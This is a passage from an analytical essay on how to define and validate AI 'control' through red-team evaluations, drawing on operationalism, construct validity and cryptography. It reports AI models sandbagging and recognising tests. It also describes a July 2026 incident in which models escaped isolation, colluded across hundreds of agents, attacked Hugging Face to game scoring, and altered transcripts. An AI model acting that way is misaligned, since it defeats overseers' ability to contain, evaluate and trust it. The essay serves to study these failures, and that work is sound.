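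These answers have awkward consequences, though. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.5% per trial and the evaluation requires 300 independent trials without a failure. The deployment has about a 22% chance of passing. If the developer runs the whole evaluation twice, there is roughly a one in three chance that the same unchanged deployment will pass once and fail once. A strict operationalist has to say that it was controlled the time it passed and not the time it failed. Most people would say that the failure rate stayed the same and the results differed by luck, but then they are talking about something other than the test. Defining control by the result of infinitely many runs would not help, since nobody can carry them out.

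Comparing companies would also be harder. Two developers with different red teams would have two concepts of control, and by Bridgman's rule they could share the word only if both teams had attacked some of the same deployments and reached the same verdicts. Even then, if only one team has the expertise to attack a deployment that handles, say, laboratory equipment, the teams' agreement on other deployments doesn't show what the other team would have found there.

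Hempel's point about revision matters even more in practice. Suppose a red team discovers a new kind of attack, the developer adds it to the evaluation, and some deployments that passed last year now fail. We would naturally say that last year's test missed something, but a strict operationalist can say only that the developer has changed what it means by "controlled". Similarly, if a deployment passed and its AI then caused a disaster by a route nobody had tried, a strict operationalist would have to say that the deployment had been controlled, because a test that defines a concept cannot be wrong about it.

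Some vagueness would also remain inside the protocol. The physicist Henry Margenau's dilemma for Bridgman's followers applies well to red teams. Requiring every concept to have an operation behind it is trivial if operations include thinking, since almost any concept then qualifies, and too narrow if they include only laboratory procedures. Much of a red team's value comes from thinking of attacks that nobody has written down. A protocol that listed every step would leave out this thinking, and one that asked for "skilled" attackers would need a further test of skill.

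The strict reading does suit some rules. Many countries make it an offence to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood, even if the driver is not impaired, because a measured limit is easier to enforce than a judgement about fitness to drive. A regulator could likewise require developers to pass a named evaluation before deployment. The requirement would be clear, and it would do no harm so long as people said "passed the evaluation" and did not take that to mean that the AI could not cause a catastrophe.

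### If passing is evidence

Greenblatt and Shlegeris treat a capable red team's failure as evidence about what the AI could do, much as Feest understands the measures that psychologists use. They do not define control strictly by the test, so their definition is "operational" only in her modest sense.

On this reading, the definition of the property removes most of the vagueness critics complain about. Once people have settled which outcomes are unacceptable, how much risk they will accept and over what period, the only serious uncertainty left is which strategies the AI "could carry out". An AI might find a certain attack after a minute's search, or only after a million attempts, and the definition does not specify how hard an attack must be to find before it is beyond the AI's ability. For now, the test counts any strategy that a sufficiently skilled red team can find as within the AI's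 reach. Researchers can replace this stand-in when they better understand how AIs search for attacks. Until then, there will be borderline cases, which will not satisfy a critic who wants a sharp line.

The answer to the complaint about testability is weaker here than on the strict reading, but Einstein would have accepted it. The claim that a deployment is controlled predicts a test result only when combined with other claims: that the red team's attacks are ones the AI could carry out, that the tasks resemble the real ones, and that someone will notice a failure. Together, these claims imply that the red team's success rate will stay within the limit, apart from chance. If the rate is clearly higher, at least one of the claims is false, but the result doesn't show which. The developer might conclude that the deployment is not controlled, or argue that the red team knew things the AI could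 not have known.

The main drawback of the modest reading is that a developer who wants to believe a deployment is controlled can always blame one of the other claims when a test goes badly. Physicists can do the same with a failed prediction, but a theory such as general relativity makes many predictions in different areas, so someone who keeps defending it this way will soon run out of excuses. A claim about a single deployment makes very few predictions, so developers need separate evidence for each of the supporting claims. One source is the trials Kaur recommends on deployments known to be flawed, which show whether a red team can find a weakness that is certainly there.

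Bridgman's contrast between stress and the electric field suggests looking for evidence of control beyond red-team results. If the only evidence that a deployment is controlled is that red teams have failed to defeat it, control is like the electric field as he described it, and a sceptic can fairly ask how "controlled" differs from "has passed". Other evidence would make control more like stress. Developers can measure whether the AI has the skills an attack would need. Engineers can work out what its permissions allow, whatever it wants. Once it is in use, the company can record attempts that its monitors catch. When these results agree with the red team's, there is reason to believe in a property that they all detect. If a red team fails but other measurements show that the AI is much better than the team's members at the relevant skills, the developer should distrust the pass, which would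 make no sense on the strict reading. The modest reading is better for judging safety, but it depends on this other evidence, and there may be little of it for an AI far more capable than the people measuring it.

A company whose deployment fails could also abuse a revisable definition by weakening the evaluation and calling the change an improvement. Bridgman's rule about overlap, if adapted, offers some protection. Under that rule, a new pressure gauge has to agree with the old one wherever both work. A new control evaluation should sometimes disagree with the old one, because it is meant to catch what the old one missed. But a better red team should still be able to defeat the deployments that the old one defeated, unless the company can show that those earlier successes depended on something the AI could not have done. A company that changes its evaluation can run the new version on the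 deployments that failed the old one and publish the results. If several of them now pass unchanged, the company has probably made the test easier.

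## Whether the definition is circular

A critic who calls the test-based definition circular could mean that it uses the word it is supposed to define, that it makes the test infallible, or that nobody can check the test without already knowing which deployments are under control. These complaints need separate answers, and the third is the hardest to answer in full.

### A definition that contains its own term

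On Redwood's definition, a deployment is under control if its safety measures keep the chance of unacceptable outcomes low enough. Many people would count "humans lose control of the AI" among the worst of these outcomes. If it is included, the definition is circular, because whether a deployment is under control depends partly on how likely it is to get out of control. Someone who didn't know what "control" meant couldn't learn it from this definition, and a red team couldn't tell whether it had caused a loss of control.

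An AI company could avoid circularity by describing the outcomes on its list without mentioning control. It could list more than a stated number of deaths, a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) on a computer outside the company, and deliberate flaws in research that the company then relies on. A coroner can count deaths without any view about control, but the other two entries need more care. The company may legitimately copy weights to rented computers elsewhere, so it has to add the word "unauthorised" to that entry, which brings in people's authority over the AI. But authority is a matter of who may give permission, so the company can check whether a named person approved the transfer. Sabotage is harder to define, because a deliberate flaw and an honest mistake can look the same. In a control evaluation, the red team knows which flaws it planted. In a real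 deployment, the company could count every flaw that does more than a stated amount of damage, whatever caused it.

"Loss of control" could go back on the list if someone defined it independently, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* collects several attempts. It defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI's behaviour, but "steer" is nearly a synonym for "control", so the definition is still circular. It also includes a scheme from Stix and colleagues (2025), who grade cases on two scales, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. Severe harm that people can still stop is a "bounded" loss of control, and severe harm that they can hardly stop is a "strict" one. Neither scale relies on the idea of control, so a developer could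 list strict loss of control without circularity.

A list in independent terms leaves things out. The International AI Safety Report, which the same paper discusses, describes a passive loss of control in which people hand over more and more decisions to AIs until people can no longer follow or correct those decisions. This can happen without anyone dying or any weights leaving the company. It may also happen through many deployments over many years, and a definition that judges one deployment over a set period would then miss it. The list will also omit any catastrophe nobody thought of. A catch-all entry for "anything as harmful as the items above" would cover such cases without making the definition circular again, but people would then have to argue about what counts.

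The old idea of losing control guides the choice of entries on the list, but it isn't part of what they mean. A critic might object that the definition still depends on that idea, since stolen weights are listed only because they are a step towards losing control. But when a city sets a speed limit of 30 because faster driving is dangerous, a police officer can establish that a car was doing 40 without deciding whether it was dangerous.

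### A test that cannot be wrong

The definition is circular in a different way if "controlled" simply means "passed the evaluation", the strict reading that follows Bridgman. The developer's evidence that a deployment is under control is that it passed, but the developer can defend the evaluation as a test of control only by saying that control is whatever the evaluation detects. Donald Gillies raised this difficulty for operationalism in general in 1972. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point, if a concept means nothing beyond the method used to measure it, that method is automatically valid, by convention or even as a tautology.

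The modest reading avoids this circularity because it treats the test only as evidence of a separate property. But the developer must then give some reason to think that the test results reflect that property.

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association spent four years working out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests are easy to check. An employer who chooses workers with a block-handling test can compare their scores with how well they later do the job. But no single observation settles how much of a quality such as anxiety or hostility a person has. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to justify a test of such a quality, which they called a construct. A construct is an attribute that people are assumed to have and that shows in their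 test results. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it.

In their hypothetical example, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies then find a correlation of 0.45 with how tense the students' friends think they are, and 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt their thinking, but almost none with social class or career aims. Together these results make anxiety the better explanation, though none would be enough alone. The argument also needs a theory of anxiety that predicts which correlations should appear and which should not.

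Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". This is another reason a red-team result may no longer hold when the AI or its permissions change.

### What the evidence would look like

The simplest evidence comes from cases where people already know roughly what the result should be. Researchers checked a scale of attitudes to the church by confirming that church members and people who stayed away got different scores. The reference cases Kaur recommends, in which engineers know the safety measures are weak, test a red team in the same way. A red team's success in these cases is less informative than it looks, because engineers can plant only the kinds of weakness they understand.

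Cronbach and Meehl thought it more powerful to change something deliberately and test again. A developer could weaken one safety measure in several steps and see whether the red team's success rate rises. If the rate doesn't change, either that measure contributes little or the red team is failing for some other reason, such as a lack of time.

Independent red teams should also tend to agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same standard to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI models. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, and the scores should be distinguishable from those for other abilities. But agreement can mislead, because two red teams with the same training and the same catalogue of attacks could both miss a weakness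 for the same reason. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of a similar problem with benchmarks, which can give the same score every time while leaving out much of what they are supposed to cover.

People outside the field are most likely to ask for evidence that an evaluation predicts real outcomes. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, treats forecasting performance in real use as a standard requirement for a score. This requirement is hard to apply to control because the definition concerns what would happen if the AI tried to defeat the control measures, and a deployed AI may never try. One would expect a year without incidents from a controlled deployment, but also from an uncontrolled one whose AI is aligned or is waiting for a better moment. An incident is much more informative, since a successful attack on a deployment that passed is evidence against the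 evaluation. A fairer check is whether deployments that pass this year can still withstand a stronger red team next year, with the same AI.

Developers can spoil an evaluation by preparing for it too narrowly. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test may still measure ability, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor one. A developer who blocks only the attacks that a red team found is doing something like coaching. A new red team with different ideas would show whether the deployment is any harder to defeat.

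Some of this evidence will conflict. Cronbach and Meehl write that when a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have been a bad one. Researchers may accept any of these explanations and keep working, but people who want to use the test should not base final decisions on it until its predictions have succeeded. That seems the right rule for control evaluations too. A researcher may reasonably go on believing in an evaluation after a bad result, but a company shouldn't rely on it to deploy an AI until its predictions have succeeded.

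Control evaluations face a milder form of a problem that affects other AI tests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse them, and asks whether models have any single tendency to refuse such requests. It follows Borsboom's theory that a test measures a construct only if the construct exists and drives the test's results. Control easily meets the first condition, because once people have fixed the definition's terms, whether a deployment is under control is a matter of fact. A control evaluation could easily fail the second, because an incompetent red team would fail against good and bad deployments alike, and its results would depend very little on whether they are under control.

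### How much of this evidence AI researchers collect

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how well developers of language model benchmarks justify them. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences to 2,189, an AI model narrowed those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 to examine in detail.

Of those 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested because these benchmarks measure things like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the articles used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and the reviewers counted evidence generously, accepting even authors'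 suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

These percentages are rough. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without peer review. It does include a clear case of something like accidental coaching. Models do well on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, but their scores drop significantly on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data.

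*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds similar weaknesses in safety benchmarks. Only 79 of those it reviewed (38%) based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. About two-thirds tested models only in isolated exchanges. The paper also criticizes these benchmarks for measuring a proxy of a proxy, since a set of prompts stands in for the danger and a score stands in for how the model handled the prompts. A control evaluation relies on fewer proxies, because the red team tries to cause the bad outcome or a harmless substitute for it. This is an advantage over a questionnaire, but someone still has to show that the substitute is as hard to cause as the real outcome.

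*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* is closer to the subject of control. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of its authors rated each study on whether it measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the findings would hold outside the laboratory. They settled differences by majority vote. No study got the top mark for holding outside the laboratory, and only one got it for coverage. The conclusions also depended on who rated the studies. For situational awareness, an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, stricter marking made the property "highly implausible" in current models and more lenient marking made it "weakly plausible".

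A standard way to check a test is to compare it with a trusted measure of the same thing. The raters did not attempt this because they found that no such measure exists. Their own scoring rules have the same problem, because they write that validating the rules would require an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is.

### Checking a test without an answer key

Control evaluations have this problem too. To check whether an evaluation can tell controlled deployments from uncontrolled ones, a developer seems to need some deployments whose status it already knows. But the developer would have to learn their status from a control evaluation.

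Scientists once had the same problem measuring temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the book of that name by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang, describes it. Nobody could observe temperature directly as a number, so people inferred it from something they could see, such as the height of a liquid in a tube. This required a law relating the height to the temperature, but they couldn't test the law without already knowing the temperature.

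The problem was practical, because different thermometers gave different readings. People could fill one with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, mark each at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divide the space between the marks into 100 equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. Mercury came closest. For a mixture that should have been at 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80, the mercury thermometer gave 38.6 and the water thermometer 19.2. But De Luc's calculation assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree at any temperature. John Dalton objected in 1808 that such mixtures were of little use for finding the true temperature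 until someone had settled whether this was so.

Henri Victor Regnault avoided the dispute in the 1840s by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers disagreed. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354°C and one made of a certain crystal read 360.5°C. Two air thermometers containing air of different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. The test required no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time. Regnault was also lucky, because his method would not have told him which type to trust if no type had been consistent, or if two types had each been consistent but had disagreed with one another.

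Chang calls the larger pattern epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast, introducing an interview with him, describes this as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of an inquiry to correct that starting point. Cronbach and Meehl had already used temperature to make much the same point. People first judged heat by touch. They came to trust mercury because it roughly agreed with touch and gave more regular results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Later, the theory that heat is the motion of molecules explained why mercury expands. By then people trusted thermometers over touch, although nobody had ever had a list of true temperatures to check them against.

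### Whether AI control allows such rounds

Developers can already apply Regnault's check. If several teams run the same kind of evaluation on one deployment and their results differ by more than chance would explain, that kind of evaluation is unreliable, and the teams can discover this without knowing whether the deployment is really under control. Developers can also correct their opinions and evaluations in rounds. They start with rough opinions about which measures are strong, and place some trust in an evaluation that broadly agrees with them. If it then reveals a weakness in a measure they thought was sound, they work out why, change their opinion, and design a better evaluation.

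Fixed points are harder to find. NYU's notes quote Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that each maker of thermometers kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". The remedy was to mark every thermometer at temperatures that are constant in nature. A deployment with a serious flaw can serve as one fixed point for control, since it won't become safer as AIs improve. There is no equally good fixed point at the safe end, because a deployment that withstands today's AI may not withstand the next one. Fortunately, the dangerous mistake is to pass a bad deployment, which can be detected by testing deployments known to be bad.

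A more serious difference is how much harm a mistake can do. A potter with a bad thermometer might ruin a kiln full of pots, but he could fire another. If a control evaluation wrongly passes a deployment, people may find out only when one of the outcomes on the list occurs, and some of those outcomes would leave no chance to try again. Developers therefore have to learn from errors that come to light in other ways. A later red team might defeat a deployment that had passed, an AI too weak to do lasting damage might get past measures that an evaluation had cleared, or monitors might catch an attempt that got further than the evaluation suggested it could. These errors can improve the next evaluation, but none is the case people most fear, in which a very capable AI makes a serious attempt at something irreversible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* similarly concludes that researchers may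 never be able to safely test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions, so weak evidence may reflect that limit rather than the absence of danger.

This leaves a problem of extrapolation, which is different from circularity. Scientists often extrapolate. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists treat the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room as the same quantity, even though they can't measure both in the same way, because a well-supported theory connects them. No comparable theory connects a red team's failures today with what a much more capable AI could do. Developers also have less time to build one than physicists had. People spent well over a century improving thermometers, and water boiled at the same temperature throughout, but the models in the studies that Uuk and his co-authors assessed were already a generation out of date when their paper appeared.

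Chang's account of very high temperatures suggests what developers can do without such a theory. Wedgwood's critics had several rival ways of measuring the heat of a furnace, and according to NYU's notes, Chang thinks each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's clay. Their main strength was that they agreed with each other. They also worked differently. One timed how long a hot object took to cool and another used the behaviour of heated air, so a fault in one was unlikely to appear in the other. Other kinds of evidence, such as measurements of the AI's skills, would bring developers closer to that sort of agreement, whereas more red teams of the same kind would not provide it.

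## How far the result depends on who does the testing

If two red teams attack the same deployment, the weaker one may find nothing while the stronger one gets through easily. A critic can therefore say that "controlled" describes the testers rather than the deployment, and that a company can get a good result just by hiring a poor red team. This relativity objection applies to deployments of today's models and doesn't depend on any claim about superintelligence.

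Part of the objection confuses whether a deployment is controlled with whether a particular team's test finds that it is. If two people search a house for a lost earring and only one finds it, the earring was there for both of them. Similarly, if a strong red team exceeds the limit using a strategy that the AI could also carry out, the deployment is not controlled, even if it passed a weaker team's test.

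The objection is much stronger as a complaint about evidence than about the definition, because developers can rely only on the verdicts of the red teams that test their systems, and the best possible red team will never attack most deployments.

### A strategy nobody tried

Suppose a developer will accept a 2% chance of an unacceptable outcome. The red team's best strategy succeeds in ten of 1,000 trials, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.7% on its success rate, so the deployment passes. But the AI has another strategy, which nobody on the team thought of, that would succeed 30% of the time, so the deployment is not controlled.

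Now suppose an engineer repairs the flaw that this strategy relies on, without knowing the flaw was there. If the AI has no other strategy better than the red team's, the deployment is now controlled. The red team never tried the 30% strategy, so it would still succeed about ten times in 1,000 and the verdict would be the same. No one could tell the dangerous deployment from the safe one by reading the test records.

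More trials would not help. If the team ran 100,000 and succeeded in 1,000, the upper bound would fall to about 1.05%. The developer would know precisely how well the red team's best idea works, but would have learned nothing about how well the AI's best idea would work.

More red teams might help. Suppose each new team has a 5% chance of thinking of the 30% strategy, independently of the others. Ten teams would have a 40% chance of finding it, and 45 teams a 90% chance. But if the strategy takes knowledge that no available tester has, each team's chance is zero and no number of teams will find it. The developer can't easily tell which situation it is in, since a team with a 5% chance will usually miss the strategy too.

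### When a pass limits the real risk

Passing the test limits the risk from the AI only if the red team can find a strategy at least as good as the AI's best (the coverage condition). The trials put an upper bound on the success rate of the red team's best strategy. That bound also applies to the AI's best strategy if it succeeds no more often than the red team's, but otherwise the trials don't limit the AI's success rate.

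The condition is less demanding than it may sound, because the red team only has to find a strategy that works as well as the AI's own. A tester who gets into a house through a window has shown that the house is insecure, even if a burglar would have used the door. The team has to be better than the AI at defeating one particular set of safety measures, where it often has advantages the AI lacks, but it doesn't have to be more intelligent. People could meet the condition against an AI that writes code faster than they do and knows more biology.

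But this condition is hard to establish, because it means comparing the red team's attack with one that has not happened. Even modest doubt about the condition can matter more than the trial results. Suppose the developer in the example is 90% sure that the team's best strategy is at least as good as the AI's, and thinks that otherwise the AI would succeed 30% of the time. If the AI makes a serious attempt, its chance of success is then up to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%, which is nearly twice the 2% limit. To meet the limit, the developer would have to be about 97% sure that the team's strategy is at least as good. If it can't rule out that an AI with a better strategy would always succeed, it would have to be about 99% sure.

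*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the behaviours and capabilities that matter in a given setting from those that evaluations have adequately characterised. It adds that uncertainty about evaluations can weaken control even if the AI becomes no more capable. This isn't quite right under the test-based definition, because uncertainty weakens only the case for believing that a deployment is controlled.

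A developer can get some evidence about coverage by repeatedly doubling the red team's time and computing budget. If every doubling produces a better attack, the team hasn't reached the limit of what is possible, and an AI with a larger budget might go further. If several doublings produce nothing better, there may be no better attack within reach, or the team may have run out of ideas. A new team with a different background should therefore try before anyone relies on the result.

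### Security against a stated attacker

Defenders of the definition can draw a good reply from cryptography, which defines security relative to an attacker. Cryptographers do this because, apart from a few special schemes, no cipher is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could try every key. Under a common definition, a scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every attacker who computes for at most t steps has a probability of at most ε of breaking it.

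Redwood's definition of control has the same form as this definition of security, since both limit how often any adversary of a certain kind can succeed. If depending on the choice of adversary made "controlled" meaningless, it would make "secure" meaningless too, and banks could not sensibly rely on security.

For example, a key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Someone with a billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second for a year, would have about a one in ten trillion chance of finding the right one. A cleverer method than guessing might work much faster, so cryptographers must also assume that no method can solve a certain mathematical problem within the attacker's budget (a hardness assumption).

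Dependence on the tester does little harm in cryptography because cryptographers define the attacker by resources instead of skill. A definition that covers every attacker who computes for at most t steps covers people much cleverer than the cipher's designer and methods that nobody has invented yet. For many schemes, cryptographers can also prove that anyone who broke the scheme could use the same method to solve a famous problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Mathematicians have worked on some of these problems for centuries, so the evidence that they are hard doesn't come from one group of testers.

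Cryptographers needed such safeguards because they had faced the same objection, that the result of a test depends on who does the testing. In 1998 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier warned amateur designers that anyone can create a cipher that he himself can't break. The profession therefore gives little weight to a designer's failure to break his own cipher, and much more to years of failed public attempts by others.

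Hardness assumptions can still be wrong. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, estimated that factoring a number of about 125 digits would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored a 129-digit number in 1994 after about eight months, largely because mathematicians had found better methods. But cryptographers knew roughly how the work grows as the numbers get longer, so users could restore the safety margin by choosing longer keys. Also in 1994, Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor such numbers efficiently. RSA's security therefore depends on what kind of computer the attacker has, as cryptographers openly acknowledge.

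A control evaluation has no equivalent of t, the limit cryptography sets on an attacker's computation. A developer could say that a deployment withstands any attack that takes less than a certain amount of computing to find, but nobody knows how to prove this or what problem an attacker would have to solve. Computing power is also a poor measure of what an AI can do, since a newer model may find in a minute what an older one could not find in a year on the same hardware. A developer can add another safety measure, but it can't calculate how much harder this makes an attack, as a cryptographer can for a longer key.

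An AI deployment includes staff, software and permissions, so it has more in common with a company's computer network than with a cipher. Companies often hire people to try to break into their networks, and whether these testers find a way in depends on their skill, just as the result of a control evaluation does. Security engineers still sensibly describe one network as more secure than another, but they seldom claim to know that the chance of a break-in is below 1%, and they normally expect to recover if one happens. A company that uses control evaluations to justify taking a risk of catastrophe is relying on the same kind of evidence to support a stronger conclusion.

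Developers can at least specify the attacker, as cryptographers do. With each verdict, they could report who was on the red team, how long they had, what they knew about the safety measures and which AI systems helped them. The choice of those systems matters, and so does the software that connects a model to its tools, which OpenAI calls the harness and considers crucial to an evaluation. Readers could then see that "withstood a team of five for two weeks" is a limited claim. To judge how that team compares with the AI, they would also need evidence about the AI's abilities.

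### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, makes such evidence harder to trust. An AI can't pass a control evaluation just by behaving well, but developers also measure the AI's skills to judge whether the red team is good enough, and red teams use AI systems to look for attacks. A model that recognised either situation could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer would then underestimate the AI, or the red team would miss attacks its AI assistant could have found, and in either case the coverage condition could fail without anyone noticing.

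In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported on training meant to prevent it. After the training, the models misbehaved much less often in tests but remarked more often in their reasoning that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this kind of awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. One of them works at Apollo Research and the other at OpenAI.

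Later measurements suggest that newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a test record as more test-like than a record of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

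These scores also depend on the testers. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The ranking of the models could change depending on which AI had produced the examples of real use. The method also assumes that models answer honestly when asked whether a record comes from a test, and nobody has checked this. A model could hide its awareness by giving wrong answers.

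Reading a model's reasoning cannot replace asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used the internal activity of six models, whose workings are open to researchers, to tell tests from ordinary conversations. Their best score for every model was above 0.7 on the same scale. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a test of honesty contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would contain one. Forkast reported that Apollo Research saw stated awareness in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It is therefore unclear whether the newer model notices tests less often or only mentions them less often.

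Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on behaviour. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they seemed to be under observation and when they didn't. Compliance differed by more than 1% in only five models.

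Some recent models, however, do seem to react to being told that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a task that tempts models to cheat, with one line added to tell them that it was part of a benchmark measuring their behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, reported this comparison for a single task and called the results very tentative.

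Models can also look worse in tests than they are. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The most important factor was how the model interpreted the test's purpose. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

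Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and the error depends on the model's guess about whether it is being tested. A developer therefore can't correct for it with a fixed allowance, such as a stricter limit. Li and colleagues conclude that results from a recognisable test are only conditionally valid, and recommend publishing them with a measure of how recognisable the test is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests that models can't distinguish from real settings. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers would have to keep rebuilding such tests.

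### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped to write the test-based definition. In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

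This was a test of the models' skills rather than a control evaluation, and no red team was playing a hostile AI. But the isolated environment was a safety measure, and OpenAI had "tested and validated" it beforehand. The models escaped through flaws nobody had known about. This fits the example of the untried strategy well, since the environment had passed its tests and the models had a better way through than any the testers had found. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the coverage condition can fail with existing models.

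The testers had also misjudged what the agents could do as a group. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. A red team chosen for having the same skill as one agent would have been a poor match for hundreds of them sharing what they learned. To determine which strategies an AI could carry out, a developer therefore has to consider how many copies are running and whether they could find a way to cooperate.

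The incident is weaker evidence about the products that OpenAI sells, because the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than it gives its customers' systems. OpenAI found afterwards that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold in the set-up that customers use. That is encouraging, but it mostly reflects how often the models try to attack, and control concerns how often they would succeed if they tried. More relevant to control, OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, if it had been running during the test. But the company had studied the incident by then, so this doesn't show how well the system would catch something unfamiliar. The outside investigators could not confirm any of these findings, because the scope they had agreed with OpenAI did not include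 how well the safeguards worked.

A test also depends on the people who receive its results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A better red team would not have corrected one of these failures. By the company's own account, one of its teams had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand how serious that activity was.

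Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the alterations they noticed were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. A test's verdict depends on its records, so an AI that can change the records may be able to change the verdict without defeating the red team.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They could not read everything themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but they write that they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

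## The argument that controlling a smarter agent is a contradiction

A developer that doubts its red team can look for a stronger one. But if Rudnick is right, no red team would help once the AI is superintelligent, because any verdict that such a deployment is under control must be false. He claims to prove this from definitions alone.

### The steps of the argument

Rudnick sets out ten numbered steps, several of which only combine earlier ones. In a shorter form, they are:

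1. A superintelligence is essentially more intelligent than all humans.
2. If humans solve the control problem, at least one human can limit what a superintelligence can do.
3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
4. So if humans solve the control problem, at least one human is as intelligent as a superintelligence, which contradicts the first step.

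The conclusion does follow from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

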